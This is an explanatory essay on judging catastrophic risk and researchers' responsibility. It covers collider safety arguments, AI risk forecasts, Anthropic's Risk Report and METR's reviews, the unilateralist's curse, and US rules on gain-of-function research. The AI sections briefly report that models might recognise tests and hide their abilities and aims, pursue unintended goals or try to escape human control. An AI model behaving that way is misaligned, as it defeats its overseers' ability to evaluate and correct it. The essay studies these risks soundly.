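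The reasoning had a gap. Even if planets were often destroyed in this way, only people on surviving planets could look at the evidence, so the Earth's survival proves less than it seems to. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, five years after the collider started running. They corrected for it and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. The gap turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider was switched on.

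The physicist Adrian Kent objected in 2004 that even the reported figure of 2 in a billion a year was too high. Over ten years, that comes to 2 in 100 million, and with six billion people alive the expected loss could be as high as 120 deaths. Kent compared this with the official limits on radiation and concluded that consistency would require a risk of no more than about one in a million billion a year. He also wanted people to agree on an acceptable limit before an experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in it to join the debate.

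In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, estimated the expected loss from a physics experiment that might cause human extinction. He valued extinction at $600 trillion and assumed a one-in-10-million chance of disaster each year, which made the expected loss $60 million a year, a serious cost for such an experiment. With Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of one in a trillion, the same calculation gives at most $600 a year. The result depends on the probability, and Posner's figure was admittedly a guess.

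The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, raised a similar fear about black holes. This time physicists offered three arguments. Several theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If they were stable and neutral, any kind that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

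That analysis concluded that there was no significant risk, without giving a probability. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote it, later put the chance below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The article objects that the chance of such a figure being wrong is far greater than the figure itself, because no physicist can be that sure of not having made a mistake.

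Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider would have to be, if its safety case were flawed, for the risk to be acceptable. They supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider and that the safety case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. Since a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without further argument.

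This seems too pessimistic about the LHC. If the third argument failed, the first two could still be right, and even if all three failed, nobody had good evidence that dangerous black holes would form. An estimate well below 0.15% looks reasonable. But the collider's risk was unusually easy to assess, because physicists had well-tested theories and billions of years of natural collisions to compare it with. A biologist who adds a new ability to a virus has much less evidence to go on, and so does a company training a model more capable than any before it.

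### How far current estimates diverge

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has collected many of the available estimates. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who see a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030, rising to 2% by the middle of the century. It contrasts this with a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In 2025 Amodei said that things might go "really, really badly", which could mean something short of extinction, so his figure and the experts' may describe different events. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, gives no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic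 researcher’s human extinction warning*.

In a study the institute published in July 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also safeguarded their models and DNA suppliers screened their orders. Over 25 years, a yearly chance of 0.3% amounts to about 7%, and 1.5% to about 31%. Most of the experts had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so when the study came out.

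Estimates of the worst outcomes diverge even more. In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, specialists put the chance that an engineered pathogen would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 1%, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.01%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The participants exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

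A good record of forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to such questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results are a reason to distrust low estimates of risk that depend on slow progress, but they aren't evidence that Amodei's 25% is right, because someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve can still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

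The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. In its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several models search the web each week and give probabilities for various catastrophes, with their reasons. They can also estimate how a risk would change if AI progress sped up or slowed down. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this carries over to unusual ones. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, and models trained on the same human writing may share its mistakes.

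If an AI catastrophe would kill only a million people, and each life is valued at $10 million, the experts' 2% estimate means an expected loss of $200 billion by 2050. A precaution across the industry that cut the risk by a tenth would then be worth $20 billion. At 25%, it would be worth $250 billion. The choice of estimate therefore determines whether a very expensive measure, such as a long pause, is worth its cost. But even the lower estimate justifies large precautions on ordinary expected value, without any special principle. A single company would account for only part of the risk, so it ought to spend less on its own.

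### A company's claim that its risk is low

Like the collider physicists, some AI companies now publish arguments for their own safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The argument rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, they could hide both their abilities and their aims, so this one mistake could undermine several claims at once.

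According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously hidden eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, and retroactively gave some chemical and biological risks a worse rating. It also raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, examined the claim about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, they agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not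 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

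In Ord and colleagues' terms, limited ability is a second argument for safety. Even if Anthropic is wrong about its models' goals, a model that can't carry out a catastrophe won't cause one. This is reassuring, but less so with each more capable model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, looked at the danger that AI will speed up research, including research on AI itself. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer that relies on its models' limited ability therefore needs a better argument ready before they become more capable.

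People can also agree that a risk is low even when the argument for it is poor. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. A developer who reaches the right answer for inadequate reasons may reason the same way about the next model and get it wrong.

Outsiders can find flaws only in evidence they can see. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled way exists to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be, even over the next few months. Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, wants companies and evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it.

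Companies have a reason to resist publishing their evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, since a faster race could itself be dangerous. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether METR chose the right one. Anthropic could reduce that problem without publishing its secrets by giving a second, independent team the same access.

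## What do individual researchers owe if someone else may do the work anyway?

A company can commission a safety report before it goes ahead, but a researcher with a dangerous idea often has to decide alone, before anyone else has heard of it. The researcher may be tempted to argue that scientists only discover things, so whoever misuses a discovery is to blame, or that somebody else will soon make the discovery anyway.

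### Discovery and application

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that understanding nature is so difficult that scientists can accept no handicaps. *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (Douglas, 2003) reports that this became the standard view for the next half-century. Scientists would produce knowledge, and others would worry about its effects. *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists* (Ehni, 2008) describes how the sociologist Niklas Luhmann reached a similar position for more pessimistic reasons. Luhmann thought that science sorts claims only into true and false and will produce any truth in the long run, however unwelcome. Bans would achieve little because researchers could break them or move abroad.

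Heather Douglas replies that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent about the foreseeable effects of their actions. A professional role usually adds to a person's existing duties. It can occasionally remove one, as when a defence lawyer keeps quiet about a client's past crimes, but only because police and prosecutors have the job of uncovering them. Nobody has the job of looking for dangers in a scientist's unfinished work. Outsiders would hardly have known to ask whether the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere, but the physicists themselves raised the question beforehand, and Hans Bethe calculated that it could not.

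Society could appoint people to do this, but they would have to follow each project from start to finish and have the power to change it. Scientists would then lose most of the freedom that Bridgman wanted to protect. Gaining knowledge also doesn't justify every harm. We don't let toxicologists test chemicals on children, even though they would learn a great deal from it.

Grant proposals often have to list possible applications, as John Forge points out in Rappert and Selgelid's collection *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). Scientists who can foresee useful applications well enough to ask for money can try to foresee harmful ones too. A common answer is that nobody can predict where basic research will lead, which is true in some cases. Discovery and application are also hard to separate. Enrico Fermi's chain reaction of 1942 confirmed important theoretical work and, as Forge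 notes in *Outcomes of Scientific Research* (2008), was also the first step towards making plutonium.

A stronger argument is that moral judgement should be divided, with scientists doing research and regulators watching for misuse. Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, considers this the most promising defence of the traditional view, but concludes that it supports only a much weaker version of that view, with little practical importance.

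A scientist whose discovery is misused is still less guilty than the person who misuses it. Ehni imagines a scientist who publishes a way to make bacteria more harmful, and an attacker who uses it. The scientist is like a person who explains where to find stones and mentions that they could break windows. That is usually innocent, but it may be negligent if people nearby are looking for stones to throw. Ehni thinks the scientist would bear a low degree of moral responsibility, probably without legal consequences. But when an attack could kill millions, even a small share of the responsibility is a good reason to be careful.

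### Smallpox, ice-nine and nanomachines

Koepsell argues in *On Genies and Bottles* (2009) that scientists should refuse to do some research. His main real-world example is smallpox. The last natural case was in 1977, and the virus infects only humans, so destroying the remaining laboratory samples would have removed the threat. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their samples. The Soviet Union then produced the virus in bulk as a weapon, and some of it apparently left the official store. In 1999 the United States and Russia were close to destroying their stocks, but some scientists objected and President Clinton sided with them.

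American researchers then exposed monkeys to enormous doses of the smallpox virus. Nearly all of the monkeys died without developing a disease like human smallpox, but a couple developed something close to it, and those who favored keeping the virus took this as a reason to keep it for further study. Koepsell finds the reasoning circular, since scientists needed the virus to prepare for attacks that were possible only because they had kept it.

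That is a fair criticism of the people who kept the virus, but it doesn't help a researcher decide what to do now. If samples are already missing, destroying the official ones won't remove the danger. In 2018 a Canadian team also reported rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail.

Koepsell's fictional example is ice-nine, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a form of water that is solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. Its release kills almost everything on Earth. Ice-nine doesn't occur in nature and has no cure, so studying it couldn't protect anyone. Koepsell has a similar worry about molecule-sized robots like Drexler's self-copying machines, which might take a person apart as easily as build a cup.

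Koepsell explains what is wrong with such research using the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethics for experiments on people. The report followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. It has three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (which Koepsell reads as acting with good intentions) and justice, which includes protecting vulnerable groups. Koepsell wants scientists to apply these principles to all of humanity, because research that could cause a catastrophe makes everyone a subject of the experiment.

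This is a good way of seeing the problem, but the principles are hard to extend beyond medicine. In medicine, respect for persons mostly means getting informed consent, which nobody can get from all of humanity. Koepsell even accepts that the smallpox experiments infringed nobody's dignity. Scientists must therefore rely mostly on beneficence, and to apply it they still have to compare the likely benefits with the dangers.

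Koepsell sees this mainly as a personal duty and doesn't want officials policing what scientists think about. The duty applies once a scientist starts to investigate a danger or publish the results. He does want funders to require ethics training, and would hold scientists morally and legally culpable if their recklessness or negligence led to a catastrophe.

### The "eventual" fallacy

Scientists often defend dangerous research by saying that someone will do it eventually, so people with good intentions should do it first. Koepsell calls this the "eventual" fallacy. Given unlimited time, people might discover everything, so the argument would justify any research. Scientists who use it also assume that their own intentions are good, that others would make the discovery, and that whoever makes it can contain it.

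Koepsell accepts the argument when the danger from others is real and the research might protect people. The proposed rule is that a scientist may go ahead only if

L + P > R,

where L is the likelihood that others will independently discover and use the dangerous thing, P is the potential benefit of investigating it now, and R is the risk. Koepsell scores two cases on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 100.

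| Research | L | P | L + P | R | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 70 | 10 | 80 | 90 | No |
| Ice-nine | 99 | 0 | 99 | 100 | No |

Smallpox gets 70 for likelihood because others may already have obtained Russian stocks of the virus. It gets only 10 for benefit because good vaccines exist, although research might produce vaccines for altered strains.

The rule doesn't work because it adds a probability to a benefit and compares the total with a risk, as though all three had the same units. The scale is invented, so nobody can check whether the likelihood for smallpox should be 70 or 81, yet the rule would justify the research at 81. It would also approve a project with no benefit and a risk of 50 if the likelihood of others doing it were 60.

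The rule even allows the "eventual" fallacy again. Koepsell says the likelihood for ice-nine rises to 100 over a long enough period, and elsewhere jokes that ice-nine would let people skate in summer. The rule would allow research on ice-nine, which could freeze the oceans, if summer skating scored even one point for benefit.

Koepsell describes the rule better in words than in the formula, writing that the likelihood of others making the discovery matters in combination with the chance that research will produce some protection. That suggests multiplying the two. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will release smallpox and kill a million people, and that research would cut the deaths by a tenth. The research would save 1,000 lives on average. If it also carried a one-in-10,000 chance of an escape that killed a million people, it would cause 100 deaths on average and be worth doing,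 but at one in 500 it would cause 2,000 and not be. These numbers are also invented, but people can look for evidence about each of them.

### Counting only the risk you add

Thomas Douglas (2013) works through a similar calculation in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*. A scientist is considering whether to find out how a flu virus could spread between people through the air. The work has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. On average, it would save 2,500 lives and cause 5,000 deaths, so it is better not to do it.

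Douglas assumes at first that nobody else would do the work. If others might, the scientist should compare two gambles, doing the work and refusing. In the table below, the first two rows use Douglas's figures. The others add a second team that has an 80% chance of doing the work if the scientist refuses. A careful team would create the same 5% chance of an attack as the scientist, and a careless team a 10% chance.

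| What happens | Chance of vaccine | Chance of attack | Lives saved minus lives lost, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist does the work alone | 50% | 5% | −2,500 |
| Nobody does it | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The scientist refuses, and a careful team may do it | 40% | 4% | −2,000 |
| The scientist refuses, and a careless team may do it | 40% | 8% | −6,000 |
| The scientist does it, and the careless team may do it too | 70% | 12.6% | −9,100 |

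If the other team is equally careful, the scientist should still refuse, because going ahead would cause 500 more deaths on average than leaving the work to the other team. The scientist's decision matters less if someone else is likely to do the work, but that likelihood can't make a harmful project beneficial.

A scientist can be right to go ahead if the other team is careless, but only if that team then gives up. If the other team might do the work anyway, the scientist adds a second source of danger, and the result is the worst in the table. "Someone else will do it" is therefore a good argument only if the scientist would replace a more dangerous rival.

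Timing also matters, even if others would eventually publish the same method. If they would do so in five years, and publication creates a 1% chance of an attack each year, publishing now adds about a 5% chance of an attack before then. The scientist can weigh that risk against the five extra years that publishing now would give for work on a defence.

Thomas Douglas discusses several objections to such calculations, including that the estimates are uncertain and may be biased, and that making them takes time a scientist could spend on something else. He suggests that a committee might make the calculations while scientists follow simpler rules. A committee would be especially useful here because a scientist who wants to do an experiment is a poor judge of how soon a rival will do it.

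Some people also object that what rivals would do shouldn't matter so much. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work faster. Accepting has the higher expected value, but Williams thought that deciding this way treated George's deepest convictions as one more item to weigh. The example is persuasive when having the rival in the job instead of George would make only a slight difference. If George could save thousands of lives by taking the job and working slowly, his reluctance would be a weaker reason to refuse. But few people can be that sure what a rival would do, or how they themselves would behave after years in the job.

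### What due care involves

The ethicist Frida Kuhlau and colleagues argue that life scientists have a duty to prevent a harm if doing so is part of their professional responsibility and within their abilities. The harm must also be reasonably foreseeable and greater than the benefits of the research, and there must be no easier way to prevent it. By these criteria, scientists have no duty to prevent bioterrorism in general, because that is a job for governments. They do have to consider how others could misuse their own work, control access to dangerous materials and report suspicious activity. Kuhlau's doctoral thesis adds that they should sometimes be prepared to limit what they share, according to Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics.

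These are sensible duties, but Kuhlau and colleagues mainly have in mind harm that is both foreseeable and highly probable. Mass harm from any one experiment is usually foreseeable but improbable, so a scientist who waited until a pandemic was likely would almost never have to do anything.

*Gain-of-Function Research* quotes a later principle from the same group that deals with this better. The principle requires the scientific community to take precautions wherever there is "serious and credible concern" that legitimate work threatens human health or security. The philosopher Steve Clarke questioned the need for such a principle, since an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already include serious risks. Clarke is right in theory, but a simple rule can help a scientist who has neither the time nor the figures for that analysis.

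Forge is stricter, and thinks scientists are responsible for what they should have foreseen as well as for what they intended. Looking ahead is part of their job, just as checking the doors is part of a railway guard's, and a guard who forgets is to blame for an injury even without intending one. In Forge's view, scientists have a duty not to do research with harmful outcomes, whereas research that prevents harm should only be encouraged. A project that might both cause and prevent harm needs a justification, and its results may have to be shared only with trusted colleagues. Forge criticises the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie for publishing nuclear data shortly before the Second World War, although his colleague Leo Szilard had urged him not to.

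Forge's rule seems too strict for vaccine research, where failing to prevent deaths can be as serious as risking them. It is more convincing when applied to publication, because a scientist can often share the useful part of a result and leave out the instructions.

Scientists can't do all of this alone. Ehni calls such duties imperfect, meaning that what they require depends on the circumstances, and wants scientific institutions to take on as much of the burden as possible. In Uppsala University's *Scientists have a responsibility for research that can be used to harm* (2013), Kuhlau proposes creating forums where researchers and other stakeholders can discuss the work and share responsibility. Official review of some dangerous experiments partly serves this purpose.

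### Shared responsibility

Suppose ten laboratories could each publish a dangerous method, and each says truthfully that the others will publish it anyway. No laboratory makes much difference by refusing alone, but if all ten refused, the method would not be published. If this excused each of them, nobody would be responsible for a result they could easily have prevented together.

Seumas Miller, also writing in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, argues that this gets the nature of research wrong. Scientists repeat one another's experiments and depend on one another's results, so they produce knowledge jointly. Miller starts from the principle that nobody should foreseeably give the means to do great harm to people who would use them. The principle has exceptions, such as giving guns to the police. Since scientists produce the dangerous knowledge together, Miller thinks they ought to prevent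 the harm together, through education and regulation.

Each of the ten laboratories therefore has a duty to try to reach an agreement with the others, even if its refusal alone would achieve little. A scientist can meet much of that duty with little effort by contacting rival groups, proposing a delay or asking a journal to set a common rule. Miller wouldn't leave regulation entirely to scientists, because thousands of them have worked on weapons of mass destruction.

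### The unilateralist's curse

Even ten careful and well-meaning groups can cause a disaster if each decides alone. Suppose each group is considering whether to release the same dangerous result, which is in fact unsafe. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one group releases it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If ten researchers independently decide whether to release dangerous work, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly choosing to do so, there is a 65% chance that at least one will release it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it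 at a conference.

The unilateralist's curse gives a researcher a reason to take other people's caution seriously. Suppose a group judges correctly 90% of the time, and that safe and unsafe results are equally common. If it judges a result safe, it can be 90% confident that the result is safe. If it then learns that two equally reliable groups have independently judged the same result unsafe, its confidence should fall to 10%. A group that is the only one willing to publish should therefore suspect that it has made a mistake, however good its arguments seem.

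Groups read the same papers and often make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If all ten relied on the same study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of release would be close to 10%. The curse also applies when any group can block a project. If each of the ten has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe vaccine trial, there is a 65% chance that at least one will stop it, so giving everyone a veto is a poor solution. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their reasons, vote or defer to what the group would decide.

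The unilateralist's curse is most dangerous when nobody can reverse the decision, such as publishing a virus's genetic sequence or an AI model's weights. If one company keeps its weights private and another openly releases a similar model, the first company's caution achieves much less.

### Staying at the frontier of AI

Some AI companies say that a careful developer should stay at the frontier because others will build powerful systems regardless. Anthropic has long defended its own existence by arguing that it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about it. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, show that safeguards work and influence regulation.

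This resembles the argument Koepsell criticises and depends on the same assumptions. The company's intentions must stay good under commercial pressure, rivals must be about to build the same systems, and the company must be able to control what it builds. Like the scientist with a careless rival, the company also has to ask whether it is replacing other developers or adding to their number.

Suppose three careless companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 6%. A careful company with a 1% chance joins them. If it replaces one of the three, the total falls to about 5%. If all three carry on, the total rises to about 7%. The careful company could still bring the total below 6% by making the others safer, but only if it cut each rival's risk by more than a sixth. If its arrival made the others hurry, it would have to offset that added risk too.

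Nobody knows the figures, but a company that relies on this argument ought to offer some evidence for it. It could point to safeguards that rivals have copied, or support rules that would bind every developer. It could also say publicly that it would stop if its rivals did, since a company that builds dangerous systems only because others are building them should welcome an agreement that stops everyone.

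Employees face the same question on a smaller scale. On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an article called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice is most convincing when applied to engineers who make models more capable. If their work adds to the danger, the likelihood that someone else would fill the job reduces the benefit of leaving but doesn't make it right to stay.

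The advice is harder to accept for people who work on safety. They can reply that if they leave, less careful people will take their jobs and the models will be more dangerous. They can also see evidence that the public can't, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment. If nobody inside is worried, there may be nobody to notice a problem or warn the public about it.

Those are good replies, but they depend on what a person's work does. Suppose a safety researcher lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people from 1% to 0.99%. That saves 100 lives on average. But suppose the researcher's reputation also reassures customers and regulators, so the company releases models sooner and the chance rises by 0.02 percentage points. That adds 200 deaths on average, more than the work prevents, so the researcher should leave. Researchers may find it hard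 to judge this fairly when they like their colleagues and own shares in the company.

Miller's point about acting together also applies to resigning. One resignation may change very little, but a hundred at once could delay a project or force a company to explain itself. Staff who would leave only if others did could tell one another so and agree on what would make them resign.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project to build the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he left. The first test took place about seven months later, so his departure apparently did little to slow the work. But he had joined for a specific reason and noticed when it no longer applied. AI researchers who stay because they think a rival would be worse can prepare to do the same by writing down, before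 they are under pressure, what would show that they were wrong, and giving a copy to someone outside the company.

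## What limits apply to biological research that could start a pandemic?

When American biologists seek public money for an experiment that might make a germ more dangerous, a policy issued in July 2026 requires their university to assess the project first and a national board to review doubtful cases. It also bars government funding for some experiments. No other kind of dual-use research has such developed rules. Scientists and officials built up these rules over fifty years, usually after a scare.

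### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA debate

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments.

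About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the research. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated danger. Containment included sealed laboratories and bacteria so weakened that they would probably die outside them. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous for the containment then available. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these conclusions into guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them as research continued without the feared epidemics.

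The public argument continued for years, and Stich (1978), in *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, found bad reasoning on both sides. Some people claimed that scientists had an unqualified right to free inquiry. Stich replied that such a right would let a researcher study professors' sex lives in their bedrooms without permission. Few defenders of the research relied on the free inquiry argument, and opponents usually attributed it to them and then refuted it.

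Some opponents wanted a total ban because a catastrophe was possible. Stich replied that stopping might also lead to disaster, for instance if a changing climate made it necessary to alter crops quickly. Manson later made the same objection to rules of this kind. Other opponents thought it wrong to move genes across natural barriers between species. Taken literally, that view implies that it is wrong to engineer a bacterium to make insulin, even if doing so has no bad effects.

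Stich took one version of the opponents' case more seriously. It holds that we should not allow an activity unless we know "with considerable assurance" that the chance of disaster is very low. Stich noted that this standard ignores the activity's benefits. Later rules for dangerous pathogens come close to it.

Stich also suggested a way to estimate the danger. For a recombinant bacterium to cause an epidemic, scientists would have to create a harmful strain, and it would have to escape, survive in nature, and compete successfully with other microbes. Experiments can measure the chances of escape and survival. If the chance of escape is 1 in 1,000, and an escaped strain has a 1-in-10,000 chance of surviving, the chance of an epidemic can't exceed 1 in 10 million, whatever the other two chances are. Where experts disagreed about those two, Stich proposed using the highest responsible estimate.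 If the benefits outweighed the risks under that estimate, they would also do so under the lower ones.

This was reassuring about weakened gut bacteria, but it is much less so about influenza. Flu viruses already survive and compete well in nature, and some experiments set out to create the harmful strain, so in those experiments escape may be the only unlikely step left.

### From the Fink report to the H5N1 papers

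The scientists at Asilomar had concentrated on accidents. Deliberate misuse became the main concern in autumn 2001, when someone posted anthrax to American offices, killing five people and making 17 ill. A committee of the National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, responded with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). The Fink report named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen to spread. It recommended that universities' existing biosafety committees do most of the reviewing, with advice from a new national board.

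The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. Warmbrod (2023) explains in *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* that almost any research could fit the board's description of dual use, so in 2007 the board added a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", for results that someone could directly misapply.

A more serious test came in 2011, after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had helped fund both projects. The advisory board first saw the work when the papers were finished, and that December it asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

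Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments in January 2012, which lasted a year. Many of them opposed cutting details from the papers, arguing that laboratories tracking bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for and that no system existed for giving the missing details only to people with a good reason to see them. In March, after considering revised papers and new information, the board voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as a sensitive product and made him apply for an export licence before it was published. Both papers had appeared by June.

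Whether or not the methods should have been published, the board considered the question too late. The altered viruses already existed, so withholding the methods would not have reduced the risk of an escape. A reviewer who sees a proposal before it is funded can address both that risk and the risk of someone misusing the methods, and can ask for a different experiment instead of cutting details from the paper.

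### Permission before the experiment

Laboratory accidents became a policy concern again in 2014. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. In October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Such research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one, and the White House was concerned about changes that might make these viruses deadlier or more contagious. The pause halted 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted.

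NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department adopted a framework for reviewing work likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Reviewers applied eight criteria, three of which show most clearly how such a review differs from a duty of reasonable care.

One criterion was that the potential benefits to society must justify the potential risks. Reviewers had to judge this in every review, though courts seldom consider it when a defendant has worked carefully.

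Reviewers also had to conclude that no feasible and equally effective method would answer the question with less risk. Suppose an experiment has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $100,000. A safer method would give the same answer but cost $500,000 more. Under a standard of reasonable care, the laboratory could use the dangerous method, because the precaution costs more than it saves. The reviewers could still refuse to fund the experiment as long as the safer method was feasible.

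Finally, the researcher and the institution had to show that they could work safely and would respond quickly if something went wrong. A laboratory with a poor safety record might fail this test even if its plan was excellent and it had never injured anyone.

| | Negligence law | Review before funding |
|---|---|---|
| When someone checks the precautions | Usually after an injury | Before the work starts |
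| Who has to prove the case | The injured person | The researcher |
| If the evidence is inconclusive | The injured person loses | The project can be refused |
| If the laboratory has taken every precaution worth its cost | It owes nothing for the remaining risk | It may still get no money |

The third row matters most when nobody can estimate the probability well, because each rule makes a different party bear the consequences of that uncertainty. If credible estimates of the chance of an escape run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, an injured person may be unable to prove that a precaution was worth its cost, and a researcher may be unable to prove that the experiment is worth its risk.

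Critics complained that the 2017 framework had little effect on most research. The committee reviewed only three projects in its first five years because it saw only those that funding agencies referred to it. The public did not know who its members were. A policy published in May 2024 would have had universities check work on many more pathogens, with a stricter federal review for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it.

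### The prohibition of 2026

Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than fourteen months. Meanwhile, NIH paused about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research on a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

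- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or better at spreading;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making a host population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

This list is very close to one the government had used since 2012. Under the 2012 policy, an experiment with one of these effects needed a review only if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins. The new policy covers any pathogen, and an experiment that meets the definition gets no federal money.

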